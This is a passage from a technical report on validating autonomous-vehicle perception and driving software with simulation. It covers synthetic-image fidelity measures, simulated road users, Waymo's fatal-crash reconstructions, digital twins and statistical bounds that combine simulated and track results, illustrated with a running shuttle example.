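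To decide which objects were safety-relevant, the experiment used an object's size in the image as a stand-in for its distance, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This would be dangerous for the shuttle, because the pedestrian behind the van appears only 19 pixels wide and a size limit could exclude the person the test is about. The developer could instead count every pedestrian whom the shuttle could reach within its stopping distance. It should also report the two kinds of mismatch separately, since a pedestrian whom the detector finds only in the synthetic image gives false confidence in the detector.

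### Whether the network used the same evidence

A detector can give the same output on a synthetic image and its real counterpart for different reasons. Suppose the renderer draws a slightly too sharp edge around every pedestrian, and the detector relies on that edge in synthetic images but on the pedestrians' legs in real ones. The outputs match until a kerbside bin hides someone's legs, and then the detector finds her only in the synthetic image.

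Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, introduced decisive-feature fidelity (DFF) to look for such differences. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, then tested it more strictly. Their software searches for a small change to an image that would shift the network's output by a set amount. It adjusts the pixels in 60 or 80 steps, with a penalty for large or speckled changes, and keeps the smallest change that achieves at least 80% of the shift. The size of the change at each pixel forms a map *M* of the decisive evidence. The software averages each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates

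DFF = (1/256) Σ (*M*ₛ,ₚ − *M*ᵣ,ₚ)²,

where *p* runs over the cells. A low value means that the network relied on similar parts of both images. *C-DFF* (2026) describes a variant that groups the evidence by type of object, so that engineers can see whether, say, the road lost importance and the sky gained it.

The 2026 study used 96 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of some of KITTI's drives. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart for every pair. Three perception networks, none retrained during the study, then processed the images, giving 2,880 cases. One network predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines.

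In 426 cases, or 14.8%, apparent fidelity was high but the decisive evidence differed. This is only slightly more than the 389 cases, or about 13.5%, expected by chance if the two properties were unrelated. "High" also refers to a rank within the batch, not to a fixed standard. Lane-line agreement averaged only about 0.12 out of a maximum of 1, and one example of high apparent fidelity scored 0.20. Half of the apparent-fidelity ranking came from SSIM, which the researchers calculated against the Virtual KITTI image rather than the real photograph.

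The correlation between output agreement and DFF was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. It would be near −1 if matching outputs were a good sign of matching evidence. On 60 pairs from two scenes that the generators had not seen in training, the values were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, all indistinguishable from zero. Feature distance also predicted DFF poorly, so neither of these simpler comparisons captures what DFF measures.

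To test whether DFF can detect a real difference in evidence, the researchers trained one copy of the steering network to read its answer from a small patch in the corner of the image, while another copy had to keep using the road. They arranged the images so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's decisive evidence was concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the chance level, and its DFF from the original was about twice the second copy's. This is good evidence that the measure works for steering, but a similar experiment did not work for the other two systems.

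Using DFF to improve the generators brought no significant gain. Nine of the ten generators were trained with guidance from the perception systems' outputs or decisive evidence, and none of the nine had a significantly lower DFF than the unguided one. The 2025 paper had reported an improvement, but in that study the researchers adjusted a generator's settings. In this one, they retrained the generators' control networks and used a stricter test. Safaei and colleagues cannot tell which change explains the different results. With 96 pairs, they could also have missed a modest improvement.

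The explanations are noisy. When the researchers replaced their method with one that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, the two methods gave similar DFF values for drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87) but barely related values for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). After they replaced all the steering network's weights with random ones, its maps still had a correlation of 0.56 with the originals, so part of each map reflects the image rather than what the network learned. *C-DFF* notes that imperfect matching also raises DFF, because evidence in a different position looks like different evidence. All the scenes come from five drives in one dataset, with one camera and no closed-loop driving.

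The grid would also be too coarse for the shuttle. Each cell would be 120 pixels wide, over six times the width of the visible pedestrian, so DFF could not distinguish a detector that relied on her from one that relied on the edge of the van. The developer would need a finer grid around her.

Safaei and colleagues suggested in 2025 that engineers could derive the pass threshold from the differences between matched real images, which would be sensible. In their experiment, however, they set it so that 90% or 95% of the synthetic images in a reference set passed. A threshold set this way can show that new images are no worse than the reference set, but not that either is good enough.

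If the detector's outputs agree on the tested images, what it relies on does not matter for those images. It matters when the developer extends the result to images that nobody has paired, which is the purpose of a synthetic test set. Different evidence can still be harmless, for instance if the detector relies on a pedestrian's left leg in one image and her right leg in the other. A high DFF is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. The developer could blur the suspicious edge in the synthetic image and see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian. Safaei and colleagues similarly recommend using a high value to block or prioritize evidence, but not using a low value to certify it.

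### Synthetic runways

Real images are hard to collect for vision-based landing systems, which have to find the runway in a camera image. Collecting them requires an instrumented aircraft, and flying in dangerous conditions just to photograph them is rarely acceptable. *LARD* (2023) introduces a public dataset for this task, consisting mostly of synthetic images. The paper first defines the cone of positions from which a landing aircraft might see the runway, in order to generate views from across the whole cone.

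*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus and French aerospace researchers, measured what synthetic images can contribute to runway detection. The researchers had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports for training and generated 10,000 synthetic ones with the flight simulator X-Plane 12. They tested only on real images, 200 taken by day and 200 by night, from eight airports absent from the training sets. They scored detection by average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100.

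| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real and synthetic, simply mixed | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Real and synthetic, with training that aligns their features | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Training on synthetic night images nearly tripled the night score, although no detector was trained on real night images of runways. The safety-relevant finding, from tests on 200 real night images, was that the detector trained only on real daytime images was almost useless after dark and even the best detector lost over a third of its score. Chigot and colleagues did not run the detectors on a synthetic test set, so it is unknown whether one would have predicted these losses. An aircraft maker that wanted to use X-Plane images as test evidence could repeat the experiment with a synthetic test set and compare the synthetic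 and real scores separately for day and night.

Zhu and colleagues address the harder case where no matched real images exist. They group approach images by stage of the approach and by surroundings, such as coast, mountains, desert or city, then check whether a simulated coastal airport resembles real coastal airports more than it resembles the other groups. This can catch a simulator that makes every airport look alike, which a single FID value might miss. But a simulated airport can closely resemble real coastal airports even if its runway lights are too bright, and the detector may rely on those lights at night. Zhu and colleagues say that the measure is not a certified safety threshold.

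### Test sets without matched real images

A synthetic test set with no real counterpart can still reveal faults. If the shuttle's detector misses pedestrians in dark coats in 300 synthetic images, engineers have something specific to check on the track. A developer can also change the colour of the coat, leave every other pixel of the street alone, and measure how the miss rate changes, which would be very hard to do with photographs. The generator supplies the pedestrian's exact position, even behind the van, so labelling errors are less of a problem than in real recordings. Chigot and colleagues' real images, for example, had automatic labels based on satellite positions, and those labels could be wrong when a camera was out of alignment or clouds hid the runway.

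Passing any number of synthetic images does not establish a detector's miss rate on real streets, even if the images have a low FID or look convincing.

Real images are useful even without matching synthetic images of the same scenes. *Synthetic Dataset Evaluation Based on Generalized Cross Validation* (2025) describes a method by Elmquist and colleagues that compares a network's performance on real and synthetic images with similar content. This is less precise than comparing matched pairs, because some of the difference in performance may come from the scenes, but the developer can use recordings it already has.

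The number of real images needed depends on the size of the error that matters. In the night example, the synthetic miss rate was 6% and the real one 12%. With 50 real pedestrians at night, the 95% range around a measured 12% would be about 3% to 21%, so the developer could not tell that the synthetic set was too easy. With 200, the range would be roughly 7.5% to 16.5%, which excludes 6%. This assumes 200 separate encounters, because 200 frames of the same pedestrian crossing the same street would provide little more information than one.

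## Checking scenarios, simulated road users and digital twins

Even if the shuttle's detector made the same mistakes in simulation as on the street, the simulation could still predict collisions incorrectly. It also needs the right encounters in the right proportions, and simulated drivers and pedestrians who respond to the shuttle as real people would.

### Where scenarios come from

Some scenarios come from experts who know the streets and the shuttle. They might list a child running after a ball, a wheelchair user behind a van and a courier stepping backwards off a loading ramp. If the shuttle passes every test, the developer can claim it handles the hazards on the list. The list doesn't show how often those hazards occur, and it omits any the experts didn't think of.

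Engineers can use recorded drives to measure how often events occur. From 1,000 hours on the shuttle's route, they can count how often people step out from behind vans, and at what speed and distance. These counts support a claim about ordinary encounters at the places and times recorded, but the recordings contain almost no crashes. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) points out that most driving logs, including the public nuScenes and Waymo Open Motion datasets, contain only safe driving.

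Crash reports help fill that gap. A developer who reconstructs 50 local crashes might claim that the shuttle would have avoided 40 of them. That claim wouldn't cover crashes that only an automated vehicle would cause. Engineers also have to supply details the police never recorded, and *The Case for Negative Data* says it is unclear whether simulations built from written reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

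In an automated search, a program varies a scenario's parameters and concentrates on the values that bring the system closest to a collision. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts such a search from real crashes. A search can establish that a failure exists, but the number of failures it finds depends on how extensively the program searched. Engineers cannot derive a failure rate from that number unless they correct for how the program chose its scenarios.

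### How a wrong frequency distorts a risk estimate

To estimate a collision rate, engineers multiply each encounter's share of all encounters by its collision probability, then add the results. In this invented example, the simulator gets both probabilities exactly right:

| Encounter | Collision probability | Share in the scenario set | Share on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks out | 0.01% | 98% | 90% |
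| Pedestrian runs out | 1% | 2% | 10% |

For 100,000 encounters, the scenario set predicts 98,000 × 0.0001 + 2,000 × 0.01 ≈ 30 collisions. On the street, the expected number would be 90,000 × 0.0001 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 109. Even though every simulated verdict is correct, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.7.

Suppose the 2% came from 200 recorded encounters, four of which involved somebody running. The 95% range for the true share is then about 0.5% to 5%, so the predicted number of collisions could be from 15 to 60. The real figure of 109 is above that range. This could happen if engineers recorded only while children were in class. More recordings at the same hours would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

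The mix of crash types also varies from place to place. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reported that collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals made up a larger share of fatal crashes in the Phoenix area than in the rest of the United States. Chandler, a city in that area, had more cross-traffic collisions than its neighbours. National crash data can therefore give the wrong weights for one town, but a single town has so few fatal crashes that its own data may miss some types.

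Automated vehicles also change the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that if one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share shrinks and the combined share of the other types grows. In Waymo's figures to December 2025, front-to-rear crashes make up about 15% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance, but about half of those involving its own vehicles. A scenario set weighted by human crashes would give far too little weight to being struck from behind.

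Some researchers let simulated traffic run freely and count the crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) reports such a test of the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The planner received the true position of every object and crashed about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers regard this as validation that their simulator can estimate crash rates, but the test does not show that the estimate is accurate. The planner may be that bad, or the simulated drivers may cut in more sharply than real ones. Only a comparison with physical driving could distinguish between these explanations.

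### Replayed, rule-based and learned road users

The simplest simulated road user repeats a recording. This works as long as the system under test drives exactly as the recording vehicle did. Suppose an earlier release of the shuttle's software drove past a row of parked vans at 30 km/h, with a car 10 metres behind. The new release slows to 20 km/h beside the vans:

1. Up to the first van, the shuttle follows its recorded path, and the replay is accurate.
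2. The shuttle slows down. The replayed car keeps to its recorded positions and continues at 30 km/h.
3. One second later, the shuttle is 2.8 metres behind its recorded position, and the gap to the car has shrunk to 7.2 metres.
4. A real driver would brake. The replayed car cannot, because each of its positions is fixed in advance.
5. After 3.6 seconds the car reaches the shuttle, and the simulator records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

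That collision is a false alarm, but a replay can also give false confidence. Suppose a recorded pedestrian jumped back when she heard the old release brake hard. If the new release brakes too late, the replayed pedestrian still jumps back at the same moment, even though there is no braking sound then. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page of a public research competition, cites replayed road users' inability to react as the reason for developing simulated ones that can.

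A rule-based road user reacts to surrounding traffic; a simulated driver might, for example, brake whenever the gap ahead falls below 1.5 seconds. Engineers can read and change the rules, and the simulation needs little computing power. But if the rules always keep a safe gap, the simulation will never include a driver who brakes late because they are looking at a phone.

Some learned road users are trained to imitate recorded people. Others are trained by self-play, in which many copies of a model drive among one another and improve by trial and error. Both kinds can produce a wider range of behaviour than road users that follow a short list of rules, but engineers cannot tell from inspecting the model how it will respond to something that was rare in training.

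### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public competition for simulated road users. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, then simulate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, with moving cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The model for the automated vehicle must be separate from the model for everyone else so that, in principle, developers could test new driving software against the same road users.

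Each recording has only one real future, so the score measures how likely that future was, based on the 32 simulated ones. For example, if a real pedestrian was walking at 1.4 metres per second, the scoring software sorts the simulated speeds into narrow ranges and counts how many fall in the same range as the real speed. If 8 of the 32 do, the real speed has a likelihood of 8/32, or 0.25. The software does this for ten features, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and red-light violations, and combines the results in a weighted average between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people in the same situation do different things.

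Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), a paper from July, gives results under the 2025 scoring rules:

- SMART-R1, a learned model that its developers refined with reinforcement learning, scored 0.7855.
- VBD scored 0.7200.
- CNeVA, the paper's own model, scored 0.7145. It trails the leaders mainly on collisions and leaving the road.

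SMART-R1 scored 0.92 for keeping to the map and 0.81 for interactions, but only 0.49 for the details of motion. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator. That score comes from the 2024 version of Waymo's benchmark, which did not yet check for red-light violations, so the gap between SUMO and the newer models is only approximate.

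The competition's score excludes road users who enter the scene after the simulation starts. This matters a great deal for the shuttle, because a pedestrian hidden behind a van at the start may be missing from the score.

### Why average realism says little about the last second

A model can score highly and still be wrong about rare reactions, even though the outcome of an encounter may depend on them. If one recording in a thousand shows somebody jumping out of a vehicle's way, a model that got every such recording completely wrong would lose at most 0.001 points.

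Suppose the shuttle cannot stop in time in 100 of 100,000 encounters. In those 100, it hits pedestrians who freeze and misses those who keep walking. If 30% of real people freeze but only 5% of simulated ones do, the simulator predicts 5 collisions when 30 would happen on a real street, even if the simulated pedestrians match real ones perfectly in the other 99,900 encounters.

Published results also show that a model can score higher on realism than another but drive less safely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than self-play models that scored 0.68 to 0.725. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording where measurement noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. A model that avoided the edge scored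 much lower than one that was more likely to hit it. The researchers found such problems in about 6% of the validation scenarios they reviewed.

Using data from real crashes may help. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that people in its generated crashes go through the same four stages of behaviour as people in real ones, in proportions closer to reality than those from competing methods. This comparison does not show that any of the methods is accurate enough to support a safety claim. For the shuttle, the developer should collect recordings of near misses and compare the simulated pedestrians only with the pedestrians in those recordings, checking how many freeze, run on or step back, and how quickly.

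### Waymo's reconstruction of fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues used real crashes rather than generated ones. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 92. After they excluded unsuitable vehicles, unmapped places and roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, 72 crashes remained. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the movements without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why.

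The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with the Waymo system, which gave 91 simulations. The system replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action led to the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder in 39. Because the system might drive more slowly than the original driver and never meet the other car, the researchers first adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would still reach the same place at the same time if neither reacted. They ran every case five times and counted the worst result.

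In the initiator's role, the system avoided all 52 crashes, mostly through ordinary behaviour such as stopping at red lights. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39, made four less severe and left three unchanged, all of which involved another vehicle striking it from behind. With only 39 cases, the 95% range for the share avoided is roughly 67% to 91%, before allowing for any error in the simulation.

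The other driver never reacted in these simulations, even if the real driver had braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent crash. That seems right for most cases, though a driver could also swerve into the space the Waymo vehicle needs. Other assumptions could have made the results too favourable. The sensor model reproduced average performance, so it omitted occasional late detections. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, including vehicles that might have blocked the view. If the shuttle's developer copied this method, the test could leave out the parked van.

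The researchers found that 20 of the 32 crashes avoided in the responder role required no hard braking or swerving. Small errors in timing probably wouldn't change those results. Some of the other 12 crashes were avoided by narrow margins, and a slightly different reconstruction could have shown them happening.

### The predictions and the fleet's record

Waymo's fleet has since driven enough miles for a rough comparison. The simulated counts below combine both roles, and the fleet figures cover 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025.

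| Type of crash | Avoided in simulation | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Injury crashes Waymo had | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 66 | 5 | 92% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 46 | 7 | 85% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 46 | 2 | 96% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 53 of 57 | 262 | 10 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 102 | 57 | 44% |

The road results broadly match the simulation results. Waymo's system did much better than human drivers at intersections and around pedestrians, and was least able to prevent front-to-rear crashes. The five injury crashes with pedestrians are also compatible with the perfect score in simulation, because 16 successes out of 16 cannot rule out a failure rate of 17%. By September 2026, Waymo (2026) put the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes at 93%.

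This is still weak validation of the simulator. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one city, while the fleet's figures cover injuries of any severity in four areas, with years of software changes in between. The close match for front-to-rear crashes is based on five simulations. To test the predictions properly, Waymo would have to record its simulator's predictions for one software release, then compare them with the conflicts the same release encounters on the road.

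The fleet data have weaknesses too. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, but calls for improvements to the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

### What makes a model a digital twin

A digital twin must represent one particular road, vehicle or fleet, so a model of a typical town street is not a twin. A twin of shuttle number 7 would use that shuttle's braking performance, while a twin of the fleet would include the differences between all the shuttles.

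Engineers calibrate a twin to its physical counterpart and update it with new measurements. Between updates, the twin can drift, meaning that the physical object changes while the model stays the same. Suppose shuttle number 7 brakes at 5 metres per second squared when new and loses 0.05 a month as its brakes wear. After six months it brakes at 4.7 and needs another 0.44 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If nobody has updated the twin, that error alone exceeds the developer's allowance of 0.4 metres.

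A live data connection may not reveal worn brakes, because shuttles normally brake gently, at perhaps 1.5 metres per second squared, and worn brakes can still do that. The developer also needs to perform regular hard stops on a track, and should use some of them only to check the updated twin.

Errors in position matter too. Lim and colleagues' digital twin of two South Korean districts had an average position error of 0.57 metres. If an error of that size moved the parked van sideways, away from the shuttle's path, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second would come into view almost 0.4 seconds too early in the simulation, and the shuttle covers over 3 metres in that time.

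Scanlon and colleagues describe Waymo's simulation platform as a digital twin of the real driving environment. The name partly fits the roads, which a Waymo vehicle had scanned, and the researchers excluded a crash because the road had changed substantially since it happened. But the movements of the people in the simulation were reconstructed largely from police records, and the other driver followed a fixed path. Calling the platform a twin therefore adds no evidence about how that driver would have behaved.

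The shuttle's developer can apply the same test to each part of its twin by asking which physical object the part represents, when somebody last measured it and how large the error was afterwards. If the street has a recent survey but the pedestrians come from a general traffic model, the safety case should claim a digital twin of the street only.

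## Combining simulated and physical results into a failure rate

The shuttle's developer now has simulated encounters, matched pairs from the track and an estimate of how often each kind of encounter occurs. An operator may want to combine this evidence into one figure, the share of encounters in which the shuttle will fail. The shuttle fails if it hits the pedestrian or stops less than half a metre short of her path. The number of physical tests mostly determines how low that figure can be.

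### The limit set by matched pairs

In every real failure, the simulator would either have predicted the failure or have shown a pass. The failure rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(real failure) = P(real failure and simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass).

The first part cannot be larger than the rate of simulated failures, so

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass).

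Simulation alone can bound the first term on the right. The second term is the rate of false confidence, and bounding it from data requires matched pairs.

Suppose the developer simulates a million encounters without a failure. It also runs 300 matched pairs, and the simulated and physical verdicts agree in all of them. To be 95% confident in the sum, the developer can split the 5% chance of error evenly, allowing 2.5% for each term. The rule of three then becomes a rule of 3.7, because −ln 0.025 ≈ 3.7:

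3.7/1,000,000 + 3.7/300 ≈ 0.0004% + 1.23% ≈ 1.2%.

The table gives the same bound for other numbers of tests, again without a failure or a disagreement.

| Matched pairs | 10,000 simulated passes | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.27% | 1.23% | 1.23% |
| 3,000 | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 30,000 | 0.049% | 0.013% | 0.012% |

With 300 pairs, increasing the number of simulations from a million to a billion makes no meaningful difference. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters, the developer would need about 37,000 pairs.

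Adding the million simulations does not improve on the bound from the track tests alone. If the simulator predicted no failures and the simulated and physical verdicts always agreed, the shuttle passed all 300 track runs, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.0% from those runs. The combined bound is slightly higher because it allots half the permitted chance of error to the simulations.

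An argument based on margins can also lower the second term. In the ten track stops described earlier, the toolchain overstated clearance by 0.5 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the simulated shuttle stops 2.4 metres short, the real one fails only if the error exceeds 1.9 metres, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the average. If the errors are normally distributed, that happens about 1.5 times in a million. But 300 pairs cannot show that the errors still follow that distribution so far from the average. A drop of water that hides the pedestrian for half a second would cause a different kind of error, so the developer also needs engineering reasons to rule out such causes in the stated conditions.

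The bound depends on several assumptions about sampling:

- The simulated encounters and the matched pairs are both random samples of the encounters the shuttle will meet, in the right proportions.
- The runs are independent, which 300 stops in one dry week would not be.
- The software release and the toolchain stay the same throughout.
- Nobody discards a run after seeing its result.
- A stop for a dummy on a track is a fair substitute for a stop on the street.

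The first is the hardest to meet, because engineers choose what to stage on a track. If they stage harder encounters than the vehicle would meet on the street, the bound still holds as long as the simulator misses failures at least as often in those encounters as in ordinary ones. That is plausible, but the safety case has to include an argument for it.

### Correcting a large simulated sample

Matched pairs become more useful when failures are common enough to count. Score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. The developer can then take the failure rate in a large simulated sample and add a correction from the pairs:

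estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs.

A missed failure adds 1 to the second sum, a false alarm subtracts 1, and a pair that agrees adds nothing. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided both samples come from the encounters of interest. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise.

Suppose the shuttle fails in 2% of a demanding set of encounters, and 4,000 matched pairs give these results:

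| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 3,910 | 10 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 70 |

The 4,000 track tests alone give a failure rate of 2% with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/4,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. The simulator and track verdicts differ in only 0.5% of pairs, equally often in each direction, so the differences have a variance of 0.005. The correction is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is √(0.005/4,000), or about 0.11 points. Sampling error from a million extra simulations adds almost nothing to that. Halving the standard error with track tests alone would take about 12,000 more stops, or roughly 120 more days at 100 stops a day.

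Statisticians call this technique control variates, or prediction-powered inference when the cheap results are predictions from a model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, multiply the simulated results by a weight that minimizes the variance. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulations and a correlation *ρ* between real and simulated results, the variance becomes

(Var(real)/*n*) × [1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)].

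The bracket cannot fall below 1 − *ρ*², however large *k* grows. In the shuttle example *ρ* is 0.87, so the variance falls by about three quarters. If *ρ* were 0.5, it would fall by only one quarter.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives that a neural simulator had reconstructed. For estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs of real and simulated drives plus 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, probably in part because each simulation started from the recording of its real counterpart. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance hardly changed. Training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, and 145 pairs were then as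 informative as 200. The researchers note that the method estimates averages and may miss the rare, severe events that matter for safety.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) found smaller savings with a robot arm that picks up objects. Using 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations gave the same precision as physical trials alone, with about a quarter fewer physical trials. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation did not help. The paper also tested up to 50,000 simulations, but the confidence interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000.

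These methods can be badly wrong when failures are rare. If all 300 of the shuttle's pairs agree, every difference is zero, so the estimated standard error of the correction is also zero. A standard formula would then give a failure rate near zero with almost no uncertainty, whereas the two-term bound gives 1.2%. Badithela and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem in control-variate intervals, which use a variance estimated from the pairs. That estimate can be too low in small samples, and in their experiments the intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulations. Their own method's intervals are valid for any number of pairs, as long as the outcome has known limits such as 0 and 1.

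After a software update, the developer has many results from the old release and few from the new one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not require paired results. It trains a network to predict the real result from whatever data is available, including simulations, old releases and other cities. This reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%. The correction must still use physical tests of the new release in the intended conditions, and the network must not have trained on those tests.

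### Sampling rare failures more often

Random simulation wastes most of its runs when failures are very rare. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) gives the chance of a crash in a single time step as between one in a billion and one in a million. Importance sampling deals with this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one a smaller weight:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ failureᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

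Here *p* is how often encounter *x*ᵢ occurs on the street, *q* is how often the engineers simulate it, and failureᵢ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. *Increasing Determinism of All-vs-all Orbital Evolution Simulators* (2025), a paper on satellite orbits, states that avoiding bias requires *q* to be above zero wherever a failure could occur.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 runs out at the last moment, and engineers make half of 10,000 simulated pedestrians do so. Each runner gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the shuttle hits 500 of the 5,000 runners and nobody else, the estimated collision rate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or one in 10,000 encounters. The standard error is about 4% of that rate. Ordinary random sampling would need around five million simulations to be as precise.

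The same weights can magnify an error in the simulator. Each pedestrian who walks normally has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a runner. If an error in the camera model causes one false collision among the 5,000 walkers, the estimate triples to three collisions in 10,000. Importance sampling also concentrates the runs on unusual encounters, where the developer is likely to have the fewest matched pairs. If the shuttle would hit 30% of real runners rather than the simulated 10%, the true rate would be three times the estimate. The standard error would still be tiny because it measures only sampling noise in the simulation.

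The weights are uncertain. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that nobody knows the real distribution explicitly, and that engineers can only approximate the simulator's. *TeraSim* also raises the frequency of crashes, and its claim to an unbiased crash rate depends on how realistic its simulated traffic is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the probabilities of simulated human errors until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The adjustment assumes that crashes rise in proportion to each error's probability, which would be wrong for crashes that need two errors at once, since doubling both probabilities would quadruple the crashes. The method repeats the adjustment until the mix settles, which should reduce the problem. However, a correct mix of crashes does not show that the simulated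 people react correctly to an automated vehicle.

### A guarantee from a measured gap

Engineers can also measure the simulator's error first and then require the system to succeed despite it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this in four steps:

1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command and record its position and heading one time step later.
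2. Compare these with the model's prediction. Repeat *N* times and keep the largest difference.
3. Simulate complete runs, adding a random disturbance of up to that size at every step.
4. Accept the control software if it stays safe in enough simulated runs.

If more than a share *ε* of all possible steps had a larger error than the one recorded, the chance that *N* random samples would all miss those steps would be at most (1 − *ε*)^*N*. With 600 samples and *ε* = 0.5%, that chance is about 5%, so the researchers could state with 95% confidence that the measured gap covers at least 99.5% of steps.

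They took those 600 samples on the Robotarium, a test bed of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. They took another 100 on a four-legged robot, which gave 97% coverage at the same confidence. A very simple model, a point that moves forward and turns, represented both kinds of robot. After 300 simulated runs, they could state with 95% confidence that the control software was safe in at least 99% of runs in the disturbed model. They then ran 40 more random tests on the Robotarium and 10 on the four-legged robot, and all succeeded. At 95% confidence, 40 successes alone rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and 10 successes only those above about 26%.

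The guarantee requires independent samples from a fixed distribution and covers only a single step. If each step of a 200-step run had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the measured gap, about 63% of such runs would contain at least one step that exceeded it. A persistent error, such as the real robot always drifting towards the obstacle, would also add up over a run, while random disturbances partly cancel. Akella and colleagues argue that good behaviour in the disturbed model should carry over to hardware, but they do not prove it for whole runs.

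For the shuttle, it would be better to measure the error over complete stops. With 95% confidence, the largest overstatement of clearance in 300 random matched stops would equal or exceed the overstatement in at least 99% of future stops. This avoids the problem of accumulated steps, but 300 pairs again cannot rule out a larger error in up to 1% of stops.

*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), an earlier version of the method, also found that the gap depends on the surroundings. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces the single figure with a function, so the permitted error can be larger at 40 km/h than at 20 km/h. To cover states between the samples, this method needs a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the gap can change between states. A sudden change, such as tyres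 starting to slide on wet leaves, would make that limit very large.

### Comparing two failure rates

Developers often have road data without a matching simulation of each event. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a 2025 paper by Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues, examines what conclusions such data can support. The paper's basic quantity is the probability that a system fails in a scenario drawn at random from normal operation.

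The paper illustrates its test of a simulator with invented figures. A vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor requires 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other. The calculation gives only 83% confidence, rising to 91% after another 2,000 simulations. Engineers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes the test.

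The two estimates differ because of sampling noise on the road, sampling noise in the simulator, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces the noise but not the bias. In the last step of the example, 50,000 simulations put the failure rate in simulation between 2.69% and 2.98%, but the 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%.

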